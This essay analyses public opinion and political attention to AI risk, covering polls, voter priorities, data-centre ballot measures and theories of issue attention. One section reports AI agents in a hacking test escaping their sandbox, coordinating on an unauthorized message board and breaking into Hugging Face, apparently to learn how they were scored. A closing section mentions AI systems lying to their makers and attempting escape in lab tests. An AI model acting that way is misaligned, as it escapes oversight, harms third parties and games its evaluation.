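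People can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still fear it. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of people in both Brazil and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. South Korea is rich, like the United States, so wealth alone can't explain the differences between countries.

### What people want done

Large majorities of Americans want more control over AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the spring, 75 percent told YouGov they wanted more regulation. In the summer, 68 percent told Annenberg that the government had done too little, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans.

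More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down, the most popular answer, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing than for stopping. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

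Wording changes the size of these majorities more than their direction. When YouGov asked in 2023, between 58 and 61 percent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question, which attributed the call for a pause to only "some" technology leaders and included the opposing view. Support fell to 51 percent, still twice the opposition. Majorities also favour caution when the question mentions foreign rivals. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China.

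In a YouGov survey, 47 percent of Britons supported a tax on work done by AI and 20 percent opposed it. Like most polls on regulation, the survey measured support for a policy but not what people would give up to get it.

Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. Three quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and few think either party would handle AI better than the other. When Annenberg asked early in 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent the states, and a third were not sure.

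## Why do so few voters treat AI as a priority?

Large majorities of Americans want tighter control of AI, but very few mention it when asked to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup has asked this question for decades, letting people answer in their own words and then sorting the answers into categories. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the results, puts "advancement of computers/technology" at 1 percent in August and September 2026, and below half a percent from May to July. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living, 11 percent the economy in general and 10 percent immigration.

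Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 1 percent is roughly ten people, and the increase since July may be due to chance. Very low scores on this question are normal, even for subjects that Americans often argue about. In September, climate change and pollution together also got 1 percent, and so did abortion.

### Where AI ranks when it is on the list

People tend to answer an open question with whatever is already on their minds. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how much this matters in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). When they asked Americans to name the most important problem without a list, only 2.4 percent mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When they read those four problems to another group, who were free to name something else, 60 percent chose one of the four.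 More people than Gallup's 1 percent might therefore call AI important if someone reminded them of it.

But AI also ranks low on lists of issues. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). A survey by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1 percent. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a webinar described by Mills (2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

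The most widely repeated ranking, from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), puts AI 29th out of 39 issues, based on an online survey of 8,559 people on 22–25 January. Blue Rose also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* used the same poll to report that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both descriptions are accurate, because those three issues ranked even lower.

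### Do prices and war crowd it out?

AI may rank low because other problems are unusually pressing. People gave Gallup about 1.3 answers each in September, so an issue has to be among the first one or two that come to mind. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years and reached a new high in late October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in an October survey of 1,119 adults, 85 percent cited the economy as a midterm priority, 84 percent living costs and 64 percent the war with Iran. A voter could worry about AI as much as ever and still put two or three other issues ahead of it.

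Pollsters may also record worries about AI under another name. Someone who fears that software will take her job might answer "jobs" or "the economy". Some polls have no category for AI. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in February to name the most important political issue, it sorted the answers under eleven headings, none of them AI or technology. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, with AI as a new tool for a system rigged for the elite.

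Gallup's figures limit how much this could explain. Only 1 percent of people named unemployment or jobs in September, and no more than 3 percent did in any month from March. Even if all of them had meant AI, its share would have stayed in the low single digits. Some of the 11 percent who said "the economy" could also have had AI in mind, but nobody has asked them. Blue Rose's evidence that people see AI and living costs as a single threat is weaker than its wording suggests, because it mostly asked about the two in separate questions and found people unhappy about both. The firm also tests which messages win votes for Democrats, and "AI will make you poorer" is a message of that kind.

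The economy also competes with AI for voters' attention outside the United States. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first worldwide, while Americans were unusual in naming politics.

### Belief without priority

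If AI ranked low only because people doubted the danger, those who believed in the danger would rank AI much higher. Jain's poll of registered voters for the American magazine The Argument, conducted in May and June 2026, found that 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely, 25 percent of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, 4 percent who put it there without thinking extinction likely, and 69 percent who did neither.

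| Share of all voters | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Voters who believed that AI will probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it near the top of their priorities. About 7 percent of them did (2 out of every 27), compared with about 5 percent of other voters (4 out of every 73).

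The comparison is fragile because it relies on small differences between rounded numbers. If the true shares were 26.5 and 25.5 percent, only 1 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and prioritized AI, and believers were slightly less likely than others to prioritize it (about 4 percent against at least 6). If the shares were 27.5 and 24.5 percent, the overlap was 3 percent, and believers were two or three times as likely as others to prioritize AI. But rounding can't change the main result, which is that at least 89 percent of the people who thought extinction likely put two other issues first.

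Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far, because someone who ranks AI third would count as not caring. Voters who say "likely" might also mean likely in two hundred years, and they can reasonably vote on rent this November. In addition, few voters think either party would handle AI better than the other, so the issue gives most voters no reason to choose one party over the other.

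### Why a danger people believe in can rank low

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Their poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. But two industries are limited evidence, and Americans were worried about factory jobs long before AI. Personal exposure is still limited, though growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers worried in September 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

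Climate change may offer better evidence, because researchers have studied its distance from everyday life for much longer. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), a survey of 1,822 Britons by Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, found that people who saw climate change as closer in time and place were more concerned about it. This is a correlation, and concern may also make a danger feel closer. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (2023), by Anne van Valkengoed, Goda Perlaviciute and Linda Steg, argued that most people already see climate change as near, and that experiments that make it seem nearer don't reliably lead people to act. Climate change's 1 percent in Gallup's table is consistent with this. Distance probably keeps some AI risks low among voters' priorities, but making those risks feel closer may not be enough to raise them.

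Direct contact may matter more than distance. In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (1978), Harold Zucker called an issue "obtrusive" if people encounter it in daily life. Prices are obtrusive because people notice them whenever they shop. For issues that people only hear about, he found that the public's ranking depends much more on the news. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries, similarly concludes that daily experience and perceptions shape national concerns more than outside indicators alone. Many people now use AI every day, but usually as a chatbot that helps with tasks like writing an email, which doesn't remind them of engineered pathogens or a loss of control.

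Another explanation is that people respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In an American experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*. People seem to picture one bird covered in oil and decide how much to pay based on that image.

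In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 British and American participants to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second futures or between the second and third. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit have argued that it is greater between the second and third, because extinction also prevents every future life. In the basic version of the study, fewer than a quarter of participants from the British public agreed.

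Only a minority of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad. The share was over 40 percent when the question was about zebras instead, about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences of human extinction, and about three quarters when they said that humanity's survival would lead to an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people ordinarily focus on the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time. Participants still thought that somebody should prevent human extinction.

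This helps to explain why the word "extinction" adds less urgency than campaigners expect, but not why AI ranks below the price of petrol. Someone who thinks the death of more than six billion people is nearly as bad as extinction still has good reason to make preventing either one a top priority. People would have to discount the danger for some other reason, such as doubting that it is close or that they can do anything about it.

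Many voters sound as though they feel powerless. Blue Rose found that 57 percent of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79 percent are concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in the webinar that voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world "less and less in their control". This doesn't prove that feeling helpless makes voters treat AI as a lower priority. The best evidence that it could comes from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 papers and found that frightening messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. The messages had some effect even without that advice, so feeling helpless would weaken people's response to a warning but not eliminate it.

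People also judge danger by watching one another. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky applied the result to AI in 2017, arguing that nobody wants to be the first to look alarmed and that no single event would make alarm socially acceptable.

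Nobody seems to have tested the comparison on AI, appealing as it is, and a small room full of smoke is very different from national politics. Politicians may well be part of the reason voters are calm. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April to predict voters' three most important issues in the midterms, 93 percent included inflation and 6 percent included AI or data centres. Staff who don't expect voters to care about AI have little reason to get their bosses to talk about it, and voters who hear nothing about it from Congress may take that as reassurance.

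### The exception: data centres

Voters sided against data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, almost everywhere they could vote on them in November 2026. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local contests, and the side that wanted limits won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a wider count of 47 measures in ten states, and the side that wanted limits won 46, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects.

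Data centres have almost none of the features that make AI a low priority in the psychological accounts. They are local and visible, and ballot measures give voters a way to stop them. Opposition also grows the closer a data centre is to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry describes, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. In ballot measures, the side favouring restrictions averaged 79 percent of the vote on specific projects and 51 percent on procedural rules that did not mention data centres.

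Local measures on data centres tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so their results don't represent the country as a whole. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to challenge the council's rezoning of about 546 acres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent still voted to overturn the rezoning. The hostility does extend beyond places like Wilmington, since national exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

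It is less clear how much data centres affected the election for Congress, and poll results again depend on the wording. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a national TrueDot.ai survey paid for by OpenAI, only 3 percent named data centres as their most important issue, placing data centres 14th of 15 issues. TrueDot also asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent reported any influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but 3 percent also named data centres as the top issue in NBC's October poll.

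Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) replies that 3 percent is a large increase on 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centres. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Voters can agree almost unanimously on an issue without many of them switching parties over it. Most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

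Most of the opposition to data centres was not about AI risk. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 percent said higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. An AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year. Anger at officials played a part too. In TrueDot's poll, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centres themselves.

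Still, 15 percent is not negligible, and the motives are hard to separate. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and objected that hardly anyone works in them, and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that wider fears about AI affected how people saw data centres, although he took their complaints about bills and water seriously. Cygnal's post-election research found that AI drove 1 percent of votes, but also that voters put AI companies and data centres among the industries they most wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

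The measures deal with land, power and permits. A town that turns away a data centre may avoid higher electricity bills, but the company can train the same model somewhere else.

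## What makes attention to AI risk rise and fall?

Voters rarely rank AI among the country's main problems, but attention to its dangers comes in surges. Warnings that AI could kill everyone filled the news in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, and for much of the time in between, few people outside the field talked about them. Political scientists have tried to explain surges like these since the early 1970s, when Americans suddenly became interested in pollution.

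### Theories of attention

The economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle* in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). It has five stages:

1. Before the problem becomes public, experts and campaigners know about it but few other people do.
2. A crisis alarms the public, and people are confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including the habits they would have to give up.
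4. Interest gradually declines as people get discouraged or bored, or as another issue replaces this one.
5. The issue enters what Downs called, in a phrase the political scientist Matthew Cahn quotes, "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and comes from something that benefits most people. Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition fit this description well. Extinction would hurt everyone, but it too would come from a technology that many people enjoy using. Downs's model therefore implies that alarm about AI will fade once people see that slowing it down would require them to give something up.

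Downs relied on his impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in US government records. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Some of this increase came from the growth of the whole government, but a surge also tends to leave behind agencies that keep working after the public loses interest. Attention can also return, as it did in natural resources, where 26 percent of the activity took place in the 1930s, 8 percent in the 1950s and 29 percent in the 1970s.

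Researchers on *agenda-setting* study how much the news determines what people think about. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in North Carolina during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters considered important almost perfectly matched those the media emphasized, though a match cannot show who influenced whom. Zucker argued that the news influences people less on obtrusive issues, which they experience directly, so it should matter more for most AI risks than for job losses.

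Politicians also respond to the news, but unevenly. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared the front page of the New York Times with hearings in the US Congress from 1996 to 2006. More coverage of a topic went with more hearings on it, and each extra story was associated with a larger increase in hearings during a *media storm*, a sudden, large surge of coverage. They suggest that Congress ignores weak signals because it can hold only so many hearings, but that when a signal becomes very strong, politicians realize they may have neglected the problem and rush to outdo one another. If so, fifty stories about AI in one week should lead to more hearings than fifty spread over a year.

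Thomas Birkland studies *focusing events*, sudden and visible events that push a problem onto the agenda. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to leaders and the public at the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had all these features, and it also produced pictures of oil-covered animals in the Alaskan wilderness. Birkland once thought that such events taught people what the real problem was, but he now thinks that a large event becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit the policy it already wanted.

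Birkland's account of focusing events implies that a cyberattack or an outbreak of disease will attract far more attention than the slow spread of surveillance. Extinction can't be a focusing event, because nobody would be left to respond. People who warn of it therefore have to rely on smaller incidents to draw attention.

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy to learn why some ideas become law and others don't. His answer, published in 1984 and summarized in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes three "streams" that run more or less independently: problems that compete for notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, including the public mood and who holds office. Sometimes a *policy window* opens, and a *policy entrepreneur*, someone who has put time and money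 into a proposal, can join the three. By this account, an AI disaster would change little if nobody had a workable proposal ready or if the government opposed the one on offer. Schiff applied the framework to early American AI policy in *Looking through a policy window* and found people still competing to define the problem.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy can stay the same for years and then change abruptly, a pattern they call *punctuated equilibrium*. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how specialists handle thousands of issues at once, out of public view, while Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time. A single interest may dominate an issue for years if the public views the issue favourably. The American nuclear industry held this position while people associated nuclear power with progress, and began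 to lose it when opponents got them to think of danger instead. Once newcomers get involved, each attracts others, and small events can have large effects.

Baumgartner and Jones use crime as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones can't tell which of the three increases caused the others. For AI, their theory implies a long period of minor measures followed by a burst of major ones, probably after the industry's image has changed.

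### The surge of 2023 and the lull that followed

*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) traces the first surge in English-language news coverage. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 published since 2005, with an upturn from about 2017. British newspapers had published only about 200, the earliest in 2007. When Cambridge academics set up a centre to study such risks in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

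AI risk became widely discussed in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The letter calling for a pause appeared in March, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out at the end of May. None of these was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since nothing had gone wrong. ChatGPT had changed what people thought machines could do, and well-known scientists then warned them that it was something to fear.

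Interest later declined. A podcast episode of 24 March 2026 with Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, was titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* According to its introduction, people moved on and began to use AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. This resembles Downs's third stage, in which people realize how much they would have to give up. The surge also left an organization behind, as Peters and Hogwood would expect. Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023 and since slightly renamed, still tests new models.

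People had stopped talking about extinction without ceasing to believe in it. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The share who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction also kept rising during the lull, though slowly. Nor had people lost interest in AI generally. In February 2026, an investor's post on X about the speed of AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening", got well over 100 million views, as Stewartson (2026) notes in *AI could kill all humans!*

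In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The company was warning about its own product, but there is little sign that this worried the wider public. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, the share who named technology stayed near zero through July. Birkland's theory would explain this, since nobody was harmed in the event that Anthropic announced.

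### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next event did have a victim, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when they escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

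The break-in was a weak focusing event, even though it was sudden, rare and harmful, and had actually happened. Nobody died, and the victim was an AI company that most people had never heard of. There was no picture as striking as one of a seabird covered in oil. The details also came out gradually, and OpenAI's own report followed only in late August.

The effect was stronger inside the industry. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, after reports that OpenAI's models had escaped. The public may have noticed too. More people named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction in August 2026 than in December 2025, but without a survey in between, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came after the break-in.

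### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the companies were "gambling with our lives". As Nolan (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he complained that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but had persuaded themselves that they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible. Coxon asked other researchers to consider pressing for different conditions.

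By the next morning, colleagues had backed Coxon up. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

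Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal the story before he posted, and he began giving interviews almost immediately. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had a Wikipedia article within a day. Anderson Cooper interviewed him on television, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini (2026) writes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that reporters who never cover technology asked her what to do about the apocalypse.

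Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests one reason Hubinger's number was so shocking. AI researchers often use a figure like 10 percent to express deep uncertainty about something that has never happened. Other people heard it the way they would hear an airline's head of safety say that one flight in ten might crash.

Sceptics objected to the coverage as well as the claim. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, considered Coxon a good source on what people at the two companies believe, but not on whether they are right, and complained that journalists seldom make that distinction. Forlini criticized Coxon for not naming a project to stop, a law to pass or any specific misconduct. In Kingdon's terms, Coxon drew enormous attention to a problem without proposing a policy.

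Polls taken afterwards show that the public was worried about AI, but it is unclear whether that worry had increased. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after that week's warnings. In the United States, a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October found that 62 percent of registered voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). A year earlier, 63 percent of adults had told YouGov that AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. The questions differ, so the similar figures prove little, but they don't suggest a sudden rise in concern.

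### Why did this warning spread?

Insiders had given similar warnings before. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, warning that safety had come second to "shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, saying that the world was "in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, collected the view counts for their posts.

| Post on X | Date | Views |
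|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma's resignation | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | February 2026 | Over 100 million |
| Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

The most popular explanation is that the audience had changed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face break-in and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive by September. OpenAI announced one of those breakthroughs, on the equations that describe fluid flow, the same day Coxon posted.

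Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Hardly anyone campaigned against them when Hinton and Leike spoke out, but several polls found that most Americans had turned against them by February or March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of that year. People who were already angry with AI companies over electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. But few people noticed Sharma's resignation, which came just as opinion was turning.

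Hubinger's reply probably mattered a great deal, because readers could dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled more easily than a senior one who was staying. Coxon was also more believable because he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's stock market launch.

Some critics attribute the attention to publicity efforts instead. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears are sincere but sees an organized media strategy by a movement he already belonged to. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* on the conservative site RedState, reports that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied having outside help. Lambert thinks it more likely that Coxon asked safety groups to share his post,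 as people often do, and that none of them expected the result. Publicity efforts can explain why he was on television so quickly, but they don't explain well why his warning reached more people than earlier ones, because the same movement had also promoted earlier warnings that got little attention.

Luck may explain much of the rest. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it. A post can start one because a few large accounts happened to share it early. Lichtenberg points out that cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience does not make him more likely to be right than Leike.

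Four posts are too few to separate these explanations, but "Something Big Is Happening" shows that a post about AI could go viral in 2026 without a disaster. It reached an audience of similar size before the break-in, with no confirmation from insiders. The break-in and Hubinger may be why the next viral post was about extinction.

### What the measures miss

View counts are the weakest of the usual measures of attention. X adds a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, even if that person scrolls past it or has seen it before. Lichtenberg at one point treats Coxon's 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which isn't justified. View counts are more useful for showing when attention rises and falls. The total passed 150 million less than two days after Coxon posted and stood at 169 million about three days later. The rate fell from more than 75 million views a day to under 7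 million, so attention to the post itself had mostly faded by the end of the week.

News databases record what editors thought worth printing, and the results depend on the search terms. Nerlich's search required the phrase "existential risk", so it would not count an article that quoted only Coxon's "could kill us all", even though that article is about existential risk. One agency story can also appear in dozens of papers.

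Search data come closer to measuring what people want to know, but they are easy to misread. Google Trends scores a term from 0 to 100 relative to the term's highest point in the chosen period, instead of reporting the number of searches. Suppose searches for "AI risk" peaked at 2,000 a day in 2025 and 20,000 a day in 2026, while total searches stayed constant. A chart ending in 2025 would show the 2025 peak as 100, but one running through the end of 2026 would show it as 10.

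Search interest sometimes changes for no apparent reason. On 5 June 2025, Google Trends showed a sharp rise in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety". They stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. No well-known warning or accident fits those dates. The European Commission opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI on 6 June, but the rise had begun a day earlier and outlasted the six-week consultation. Public interest usually fades over days or weeks, so the abrupt end looks more like the result of automated searches or a change in Google's data than a sudden loss of interest. Someone relying on the chart alone would see a two-month surge of public concern that may not have happened. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" later that August is much easier to trust because it coincided with news of teenagers' suicides.

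### What remained by November

Counts of news stories and searches that run through November 2026 are hard to find, so the evidence comes mostly from polls. They suggest that the events of September changed voters' priorities very little. Gallup's figure for technology was the same in September as in August, and AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes in Cygnal's post-election research.

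General opinion of AI was still negative in all five surveys that *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared on 16 November. But its Pew figures match Pew's survey from June, before both the break-in and Coxon's resignation. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reviewed five polls from 2026 and found that between 55 and 77 percent thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the range can't show a trend. The clearest change on a repeated question was in Reuters/Ipsos polling, where opposition to the government using AI to choose military targets grew from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent in October 2026, but there was more than a year of other news between those dates.

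Press coverage of AI risk rose in September and politicians responded, but the share of Americans calling AI the most important problem did not rise with them, unlike the share naming crime in the 1960s. In a note introducing Josh of Arc's *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (2026), the writer Claire Berlinski called the uproar "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. By early December Congress had passed no law to regulate AI, though its members had proposed several serious bills.

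### Do warning shots lead to action?

Many people who fear losing control of AI hope for a *warning shot*, an incident frightening enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this hope is mistaken. In *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The incidents took their least worrying form, happening only some of the time and in contrived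 settings. They argue that a slightly more serious attempt is then no longer news, and that by the time one succeeds it is too late. Once people have rightly dismissed an alarm as premature, it is harder to raise again when there is better reason for it. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

They also argue that people will probably draw the wrong lesson from any visible disaster. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so the disaster will be caused by a weaker system or a person using one. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, AI companies could say that the answer was a better AI to defend against pandemics. Societies often respond badly even to enormous shocks. Covid-19 drew the whole world's attention to dangerous viruses. By August 2025, scientists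 still didn't know whether it had come from a laboratory, but there was little global restriction on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

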